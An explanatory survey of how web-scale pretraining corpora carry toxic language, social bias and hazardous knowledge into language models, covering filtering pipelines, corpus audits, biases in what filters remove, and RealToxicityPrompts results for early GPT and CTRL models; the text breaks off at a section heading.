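# Toxic language, social bias and hazardous knowledge that language models learn from web-scale training data

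## What web-scale training data is and how a model learns from it

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and estimates how likely each possible next word is. It can write by choosing one word after another. Developers first train the model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Most of the model's vocabulary, style and factual knowledge comes from this text. The web also contains insults, stereotypes and instructions for doing harm, and many researchers think models reproduce all of these because they learned them from the corpus. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that web datasets contain hate speech, misinformation and explicit material, and that this content carries over into what models write.

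### From web crawl to corpus

Many corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. By its own count, 64% of large language models trained on its data. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, collected in two weeks. The organisation publishes a new crawl about once a month.

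Raw pages are poor training material, and developers throw most of them away. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for the Allen Institute for AI's family of fully open models. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives and extracted the readable text from the web code around it. They then used a blocklist of web addresses to remove spam and adult sites, and simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or highly repetitive. They kept only the pages that a language classifier identified as English. Next, they removed exact copies, then near-copies (such as the same article on two sites with different headers), then long passages repeated across the collection.

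| Stage of the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages collected | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklist, rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

A small classifier then gave each remaining page a quality score. Its examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations and answers to questions, and its examples of bad text were a sample of web pages, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful explanation. Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages by topic and score, dropped low-scoring ones and repeated the best up to seven times. The training mix therefore has different proportions from both the web and the cleaned pool.

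Of all these steps, only the blocklist rejects pages for objectionable subject matter. Other developers do more, though it is often hard to tell how much. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out. Some developers take only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, follow links that Reddit users voted for, or keep pages that resemble such sources. Others remove pages using a list of web addresses, a list of forbidden words or a toxicity classifier. A few use human reviewers, and some reports mention only an internal safety policy. Most developers do not release the scripts needed to repeat the filtering.

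In recent pipelines, safety filters usually seem to remove far less data than deduplication does. For *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blacklist of spam and adult sites then removed another 5.5%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves detectors for individual harms to future work. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers still rely on simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text.

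The resulting dataset is too large for anyone to check by reading it. The 9.7 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 average nearly 4,000 characters each, and a person who read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 80,000 years. Software has to judge the documents instead, which is often difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, for data in general, whether a document is harmful depends on context. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a medical article on suicide prevention, which a keyword filter may reject because it contains the word "self-harm". Their own scheme separates text that discusses a harm from text that promotes it.

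### The next-token loss

Before training, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which may become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely.

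The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define it as the average, over texts x from the training distribution p, of

−log q(x)

where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text. Since q(x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, the loss is a sum with one term per token. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing. With natural logarithms, a token at 50% adds 0.69 and a token at 1% adds 4.6. A token that the model had ruled out altogether would make the loss infinite.

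Suppose that a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus and that an abusive continuation follows it 3 times. If the model gives abuse the probability q, its average loss on this choice is

−0.03 log q − 0.97 log(1 − q)

At q = 0.1% the loss is 0.208, because the model gives too little probability to abuse in the three cases where it occurs. At q = 10% the loss is 0.171, because the model gives too much probability to abuse in the other 97. Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 3%, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.135. Likewise, for any number of possible continuations, the loss equals a fixed amount set by the corpus plus a gap that is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies. The formula doesn't depend on what a continuation means, so a slur and a street name that each occur 3% of the time are treated the same way.

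Most long passages in real text occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. When training is complete, though, the model's total probability q(A) for any set of texts A, such as all abusive ones, should equal the set's share p(A) of the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probability for each text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities again sum to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A). If the two differ, some change in s would lower the loss, so training is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues use this calculation for texts above a certain probability, but the algebra holds for any set.

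So a well-trained model that is flexible enough to make such adjustments should give abuse about the same total probability as it has in the corpus. But the model could still distribute that probability wrongly across contexts, for example by putting too much after the name of one group and too little after another.

A model's output also depends on how software picks tokens from the probabilities. If the software draws at random according to those probabilities, a model that assigns a 3% probability to an abusive continuation of some phrase has a 53% chance of producing it at least once in 25 independent attempts. If the software always takes the most likely token, which Chang and Bergen call greedy sampling, the abusive continuation never appears. Greedy sampling can also amplify a tendency. If the model assigns 60% to "he" and 40% to "she", the output is "he" every time.

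### Base models and assistants

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on written examples of good answers, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a prediction of what people prefer. Ettinger and colleagues made several assistants from one base model this way, and used over 90% of their computing power on the base model.

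The frequency argument applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that post-trained models may depart from the training distribution because reinforcement learning has a different objective, and post-training does reduce some of the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models pick up. Developers also use post-training to make models safer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training a separate copy of the model on safety data, then merging what it learned with the abilities of a second copy.

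Researchers disagree about how deeply safety fine-tuning changes a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of models, cites research that describes this training as a wrapper that suppresses abilities without removing them. If that is right, an assistant's politeness is weak evidence that its base model learned nothing harmful. Most people never use a base model, so tests of base models are limited evidence of what users encounter.

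General training and post-training have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and worked reasoning to about the last 100 billion tokens of general training. A recent base model is therefore less of a pure imitator of web pages than the models of 2019 and 2020 were.

### Toxicity, social bias and hazardous knowledge

Toxic language is rude, disrespectful or hateful. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web and showed that five models of the time could continue even harmless ones with toxic text. They called this toxic degeneration. They had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, too much for people to read, so they used Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They counted text as toxic if it scored about 0.5 or higher, and most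 later studies do the same.

Implicit toxicity is harmful text that contains no offensive words and works through sarcasm, euphemism or insinuation. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) showed that a chatbot can write such text on request, and that each of five classifiers missed more than half of it.

Social bias is an association between groups of people and traits. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had two models complete phrases such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as", and compared how favourably the completions portrayed each group. They call this regard, and distinguish it from sentiment, the general mood of a text. One of their example sentences describes someone as a pimp with a happy friend, which has positive sentiment but negative regard.

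Hazardous knowledge means facts and methods that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public multiple-choice test for it. The questions cover proxy knowledge, which is closely related to the dangerous material but safer to publish. A model that fails the test probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to build a weapon.

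These harms take different forms in a corpus. Toxicity is a manner of speaking that a reader can usually spot in a single sentence. Bias is a matter of proportions. A sentence about a woman who works as a babysitter is fine on its own, but a million pages that give women that job and men another create a bias that deleting any one page would not remove. Hazardous knowledge consists of precise facts, often in sober and well-written documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives virology papers as an example, and a filter for profanity or bad prose would keep all of them.

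A model can pick up an abusive tone from many interchangeable examples, but it can learn a fact that follows no pattern only if that fact appears in the corpus, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus occur exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Some details of a laboratory protocol are presumably as arbitrary as a birthday, which is one reason to expect that removing documents will be more effective at keeping a model from learning such knowledge than at preventing a propensity such as rudeness.

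### The causal claim in three steps

Developers have long treated the link from data to harm as settled. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on a widely used family of models from Meta, states that language models reproduce and amplify biases in their training data, and cites Sheng and colleagues among others. But Sheng and colleagues measured only generated text. They did not compare it with the text that the models had trained on, so their results show bias in the output and leave its origin open. The claim is easier to test in parts:

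1. The harmful text is in the corpus that the model trained on, after all filtering.
2. The model learns the harmful manner, association or fact from that text, and would lack it, or have less of it, if the text were absent.
3. The model outputs it in use, after post-training and in response to what people actually ask.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers have found toxic, abusive and even illegal content in common pretraining datasets. Auditing datasets for such content is the first step, but its presence alone is weak evidence of its effect on a model. A model might be trained on a page once among trillions of tokens and retain almost nothing of it.

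The second step is to establish whether the model would behave differently without the text in question. The most direct test is to train two models whose data differ only in that text. This is expensive, so researchers also trace outputs back to particular documents or try to remove what a finished model has learned. Without such evidence, other explanations remain possible. An insult may echo the user's prompt, a prejudice may come from the examples used in post-training, and a model that has learned ordinary grammar and a list of swear words may be able to compose abuse unlike any document in its training data.

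The third step can fail even where the first two hold. A base model may have learned a dangerous method that the assistant built on it reliably refuses to explain. That refusal is a weaker safeguard in open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and try to remove it with further training.

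## Audits of web corpora and of the filters applied to them

The first step of the causal claim, that a model's training corpus contains harmful text, is the easiest to check because it doesn't require testing the model. Researchers score the documents with a classifier, or search them for particular words, and count what they find. The counts vary greatly with the tool and the definition of harm.

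### Toxic documents in GPT-2's training data

Gehman and colleagues audited two corpora of about 8 million documents each, both made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. One is the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and the other is OpenWebText, a public replica of it. Perspective API gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus (about 344,000) and 2.1% of those in OpenWebText (about 168,000). An earlier study had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of what people post online is abusive. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the corpora merely reflect this natural rate, although the 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus is somewhat above that range.

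WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2, was twice as toxic as its open replica, OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities and words. This is weak evidence about how well blocklists work, because the gap may come from other differences between the corpora, which cover different periods and overlap by only about 29%. But the blocklist clearly let a lot of toxic text through.

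OpenWebText includes each page's web address, so Gehman and colleagues could look up where people had shared it on Reddit. At least 212,000 documents, about 3%, came from links in communities that Reddit has banned or quarantined (put behind restricted access). GPT-2's corpus has no addresses, but at least 2.3 million of its documents also appear in OpenWebText. At least 63,000 of these overlapping documents were shared in banned or quarantined communities, including 40,000 in The_Donald and 4,000 in WhiteRights. At least 272,000 of the overlapping documents came from news sites that fact-checking researchers rate as having low or mixed reliability.

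A link posted in a hateful community may well lead to an ordinary news article, so these figures are not counts of hateful pages. However, documents linked from the banned and quarantined communities scored as considerably more toxic than the rest, and less reliable news sites had a higher proportion of toxic articles.

### Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb

Most newer corpora draw on general web crawls instead of Reddit links. Mendu and colleagues took a million pages each from raw Common Crawl, C4 (a cleaned version of a single 2019 crawl) and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each page for five kinds of harm. Their prompt separates toxic pages, which promote the harm, from topical pages, which only discuss it. For example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while an article about drug policy is topical.

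| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: misinformation and ideological bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Toxic, any harm** | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| **Topical, any harm** | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

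Sexual content accounts for about half of the toxic pages in the raw crawl, and both filtered corpora have much less of it. The shares for the other four harms add up to 2.1% in the raw crawl, 1.9% in C4 and 3.4% in FineWeb. FineWeb has nearly twice the raw crawl's share of toxic self-harm pages, which consist mostly of extreme dieting and suicidal ideation. One likely reason is that quality filters discard shopping pages, so news, health and law make up a larger share of what remains. Mendu and colleagues explain the rise in topical pages this way, and the explanation would also apply to toxic pages on the same subjects.

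C4 and FineWeb contain about three pages that discuss harmful subjects harmlessly for every toxic page. A filter based only on a page's subject would therefore remove about three harmless pages for each harmful one.

Mendu and colleagues tested GPT-4o's labels against those of two experts, who labelled 491 pages by hand. GPT-4o's precision was 0.87, meaning 87% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic, and its recall was 0.79, meaning it found 79% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, precision fell to 0.73 and recall to 0.61, mainly because of news pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. Mendu and colleagues also trained a smaller, cheaper classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels. Its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.81 overall, but 0.59 and 0.44 for hate and violence. HarmFormer's figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, so they don't count any mistakes it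 learned from GPT-4o's labels.

Precision on a test set rich in harmful pages is also weak evidence of precision on the web at large. If 0.3% of web pages promote hate, and a classifier flags all of them but also flags 1% of the other pages, more than three quarters of its flags are wrong.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a safety classifier that rated 4.7% of the documents in a large corpus as harmful, meaning a score of at least 3 on a scale up to 5. The researchers then had a sample annotated again. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severe, only 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Among documents with a score of 3, the lowest that counted as harmful, 85% received a lower score the second time. The true share of harmful documents is therefore probably well below 4.7%,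 unless the classifier also missed many harmful documents.

Percentages from different audits are hard to compare because each team uses its own classifier, threshold and definition. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish a standard "data safety report card" with each corpus. It would show the distribution of safety scores in a sample and the number of times phrases from each category of harm occur per million tokens.

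### A small corpus modelled on children's language

Toxic text also appears outside indiscriminate web crawls. The BabyLM Challenge is a research competition where teams train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. The organisers' corpus contains speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran toxicity and hate speech classifiers on the sentences in this corpus. For comparison, they rebuilt the training corpus of BERT, an influential 2018 model, from Wikipedia and free online books.

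Trhlik and colleagues found that 3.12% of sentences in the BabyLM corpus were toxic, compared with 0.95% in the BERT corpus. For hate speech, the figures were 0.55% and 0.34%. The BabyLM corpus also contained openly racist and sexualised terms. Words associated with men made up 2.07% of it and words associated with women 1.03%. The imbalance was smaller in the BERT corpus, at 1.83% to 1.30%.

The organisers accepted the finding in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). They report that models trained on the corpus had already produced hate speech in conversations with a teacher model, and they release a detoxified version. Film subtitles make up about a fifth of the words in that version and are a plausible source of the problem, since films contain plenty of swearing and insults. The percentages are shares of sentences, so they are not comparable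 with the shares of documents in the larger corpora. The corpus is small enough for a team to inspect by hand, but it had been in use for years before anyone published this count.

### Hazardous technical text

There is much less evidence on how much hazardous knowledge web corpora contain. The closest thing to an audit is *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), by Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues. They built a search index for 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens for Apertus, a family of fully open Swiss models. Their searches included 17 chemicals from a book on chemical warfare agents that had been freely available online. They suspected that excerpts from the book had ended up in training corpora.

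Nearly 3 million English documents contained at least one of the terms, as did 580,000 German ones and smaller numbers in six other languages. The most frequent terms were common substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that most mentions would have nothing to do with weapons. Among the rarer, more informative terms, some compounds that the researchers regard as unequivocally connected to chemical weapons appeared in substantial numbers of non-English documents, so an English-only filter would miss those documents. A document that names a compound may still be a history article or a safety regulation, and the study does not establish how many documents explain how to make any of the substances.

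In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails (classifiers that check a deployed model's prompts and answers) on 257,210 web sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged. Meta's Llama Guard assigned 6.7% of its unsafe verdicts on these sentences to "indiscriminate weapons". Based on the range of totals in the paper, that is about 260 to 720 sentences, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the sample. Nobody checked whether these sentences contained anything useful to an attacker.

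Hazardous documents are hard to count partly because it is hard to decide which ones qualify. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, describes the lack of a clear definition of "hazardous" information as a major obstacle to good safeguards. Biomedical research comprises tens of millions of articles, and the high-risk part is probably a small subset that overlaps with useful science. Judging whether a protocol would help to make a weapon takes an expert, and a public list of the documents that would help most is itself a hazard. For now, the best available figures are the shares of documents that biology filters remove in pretraining experiments, but the filters may flag far more than what is dangerous.

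### Whose text the filters remove

Filters also change a corpus by what they remove, and the best-documented example is the blocklist used to build C4. C4's creators discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene and otherwise bad words", originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the difference between versions of C4 rebuilt with and without this step.

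The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average of those that remained. A long document is more likely to contain a forbidden word, so a rule that rejects a page for one word tends to remove long pages as well as obscene ones.

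Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear in removed documents than the other identity terms they examined. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was the kind of material the blocklist was meant to catch, but the blocklist also removed many ordinary documents.

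They also estimated the dialect of each document with a model based on tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the corpus. Based on these figures, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist, so most of its scarcity has other causes. One may be the makeup of the crawl, since about half of the pages in C4 came from servers in the United States. India, with one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is an imperfect guide to who wrote a page, and a dialect model trained on tweets may misjudge longer documents.

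Stranisci and Hardmeier, whose survey of filtering methods was discussed earlier, also tested seven filters on pages from a 2024 crawl. They identified the people named in each sample, about 128,000 mentions on average, and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They then measured what share of each group's mentions each filter would remove. The Shutterstock list in the table is the one used to filter C4, applied here to sentences instead of whole pages.

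| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
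| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Most of the harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, in some cases three or four times as often. The amounts removed are small, though, and with Perspective API the difference almost disappears. Part of the gap reflects the subject matter of the pages. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations in the sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad.

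The two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText, removed far more text but were poor at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so filtering increased their share of the corpus. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. These results matter for recent corpora because their developers rely heavily on quality scores.

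The harm filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed quite different documents.

In a 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails. Two of the guardrails agreed fairly well with the Shutterstock list, which is mostly sexual vocabulary, but much less with the filters designed for hate speech. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba, flagged 68.3% and 43.6% respectively. The list also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central America.

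Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the figures do not mean that the list would remove three quarters of all mentions of transgender people. If the other filters rarely flag sentences about a group, the remaining filter accounts for nearly all the flagged sentences, and its rate approaches 100%. The Central American figure appears to be an example, since the two toxicity classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. The 2025 figures count all mentions, so they better indicate how much text about a group the filters remove.

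Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the error rate on ordinary text may be much lower. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences in which one guardrail found toxic or demeaning content.

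### Why a mention of a group looks like abuse

A word-list filter flags a term regardless of who uses it or why. In the 2025 test, the most frequent matches from the HateBase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", which are all common in history books and biographies. Some words that are insults from outsiders are ordinary among members of the group. Dodge and colleagues point out that people find a reclaimed racial slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a crawled page seldom identifies its author.

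Classifiers make a similar mistake for statistical reasons. They learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and people who attack a group usually name it. If 10% of the training comments are toxic, and a group's name appears in 5% of the toxic comments but only 1% of the harmless ones, a comment with that name has a 36% chance of being toxic. A classifier with no other information would be right to raise the comment's score from 10% to 36%. In a corpus of news and reference pages where only 1% of the text is toxic, the same word frequencies give a true chance of about 5%, but the classifier still assigns 36%. A few other suspicious words may then push the passage over the threshold.

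Better classifiers partly correct this by using the rest of the sentence. Gehman and colleagues cite research in which toxicity detectors overestimated the toxicity of harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English. They attribute this partly to the detectors' reliance on individual words. Human labels also contribute, because annotators' identities affect what they consider hateful.

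Many pages on the open web that contain the word "lesbian" are pornography, so a filter that removes pages with that word will often remove pornography. But it will also remove the other pages, which may be most of what a model could have learned about lesbians from non-pornographic sources. A strict filter can therefore make the corpus both less toxic and less representative.

### From presence to effect

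Audits have found toxic text in major public corpora after filtering, and can sometimes trace it to particular sites and communities. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models because they cannot inspect the training data. An audit of a corpus also does not show how the developer used it. When developers repeat some pages and drop others, as with Olmo 3, a document's share of the corpus differs from its share of the text the model is trained on.

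Dodge and colleagues looked for the same bias in both a corpus, C4, and a model. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on one that Google had trained on C4. Each question described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which was a bad driver. Among the 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were especially favourable to "Jewish" and especially unfavourable to "Arab". The researchers then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention either group. In paragraphs with "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% in those with "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera.

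The model's bias matches a difference in its training text, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the difference caused the bias. UnifiedQA was further trained on question-answering data, which may have contributed.

A count of derogatory words in training data cannot predict how a model will behave. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found at least one term from a lexicon of slurs and other derogatory language in more than 1.2 billion English documents in the training data of the language model Apertus, yet the model does well on toxicity tests. The most common English matches were words related to sex, which also appear in plenty of harmless text, and its developers had already run toxicity filters in nine languages.

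A classifier's estimate of how much text is toxic is more useful, because researchers can compare it with a model's output. If 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents are toxic and the model has learned their distribution well, then roughly 4.3% of comparable documents that it generates without a prompt should be toxic too. Researchers can check this only by generating text with the model.

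## Prompting tests for toxic text

In a prompting test, researchers give a model the beginning of a text, let it continue, and score the continuation with a classifier. They don't need access to the training data. RealToxicityPrompts, by Gehman and colleagues, made this a standard test that researchers still use. Its best-known result is a "toxicity probability" of about one half on harmless prompts. This means that for about half of those prompts, at least one of a model's 25 continuations was scored as toxic, so the share of all continuations that were toxic could be much lower.

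### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues split OpenWebText, the public replica of GPT-2's training corpus, into sentences and kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long. They scored each sentence with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each of four bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 or more. They then cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the human-written continuation. After they removed non-English text and very long prompts, about 99,000 prompts remained, averaging 12 tokens.

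They also scored the two halves of each sentence separately. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic. But half of the full sentences had scored as toxic, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are the openings of sentences that turned toxic later. Toxic sentences are much rarer in ordinary web text, so the non-toxic prompts, though harmless as worded, lead to abuse far more often than a random half-sentence from the web would. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would continue many of them with toxic text.

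The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The software picks each token by nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of candidates that together hold 90% of the probability. This keeps the text fluent but may also exclude some rare abusive text.

Let P be the set of prompts, c(p,1) to c(p,25) the continuations of prompt p, and t the Perspective score. The test has two measures:

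expected maximum toxicity = (1/|P|) Σₚ maxᵢ t(c(p,i))

toxicity probability = (1/|P|) × the number of prompts p with maxᵢ t(c(p,i)) ≥ 0.5

The first is the average score of the worst continuation out of 25. The second is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation. Both rise with the number of continuations sampled per prompt, even though the model stays the same.

### Results for the first five models

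OpenAI trained GPT-1, its 2018 model, on about 7,000 books. It trained GPT-2, tested here in its smallest version, on web pages linked from Reddit, and GPT-3 on Common Crawl, books, Wikipedia and an expanded version of GPT-2's corpus. The fourth model, CTRL, imitates different kinds of sources depending on the control code at the start of a text. Gehman and colleagues tested it with the codes for web links and Wikipedia, and counted the Wikipedia version (CTRL-Wiki) as a fifth model.

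| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The models are remarkably alike. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2, and its scores are almost the same.

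To see how often a single continuation is toxic, suppose first that each one has the same chance r. A prompt then gets through 25 attempts without any toxic text with probability (1 − r)^25, so for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts

1 − (1 − r)^25 = 0.48, which gives r = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

or about one continuation in 39. In reality some prompts are riskier than others, and this can only raise the average. For example, if half of the prompts had a rate of zero and the other half 5.2%, the average would still be 2.6%, but the toxicity probability would be only 0.37, because a risky prompt that produces three toxic continuations counts no more than one that produces a single one. The rates would have to be higher to reach 0.48. The true average is therefore at least 2.6%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 8.1% for GPT-2 on toxic prompts, and on non-toxic prompts 2.3% for CTRL-Wiki and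 3.6% for GPT-1.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, replicated the test on a subset of the prompts, sampling one continuation per prompt from the small GPT-2 with the same sampling settings. They report that 4.2% of continuations from non-toxic prompts were toxic. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would have been 0.66, well above the 0.48 that Gehman and colleagues measured. So the risk is probably concentrated in some of the prompts, though the subset may not be typical and Perspective API may have changed since 2020.

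Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity from each of the five models. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were harmless but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "So, I'm starting to think she's full". A model can finish that sentence with a swear word just by having learned the idiom from its corpus. The idiom could have come from a novel or a film review, so removing hateful pages would probably not have prevented the model from learning it.

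### Text generated without a prompt

Gehman and colleagues also had each model write 10,000 passages given only a start-of-text marker. All five models reached an expected maximum toxicity above 0.5 within 100 passages, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

For GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 was 0.33. Every passage has the same starting point, so prompts don't vary and the formula gives the average rate itself, which is 1.6%. For the medium-sized GPT-2, which trained on the same corpus, the chance was 0.45 and the rate 2.4%. These rates are somewhat below the 4.3% of toxic documents in the corpus. One would expect a difference, because a 20-token passage is less likely to contain an insult than a whole web page, and because nucleus sampling leaves out the least likely words. The comparison is too rough to confirm that GPT-2 reproduces the toxic share of its corpus, but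 it gives no sign that the model greatly exceeds it.

The ranking of the models also fits the idea that toxicity comes from the data. GPT-1 produced toxic text after the fewest passages, and Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 sentences from its book corpus and found that 9.1% were toxic. GPT-2 and CTRL, whose training data overlap, were similarly toxic, as was GPT-3, whose data OpenAI designed to resemble GPT-2's. CTRL-Wiki was much less toxic than the others.

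GPT-1 was the most toxic of the five models, both with and without prompts, even though its training corpus contained no web pages. The toxic language in the novels it was trained on was apparently enough to produce this result.

### The model steered towards Wikipedia

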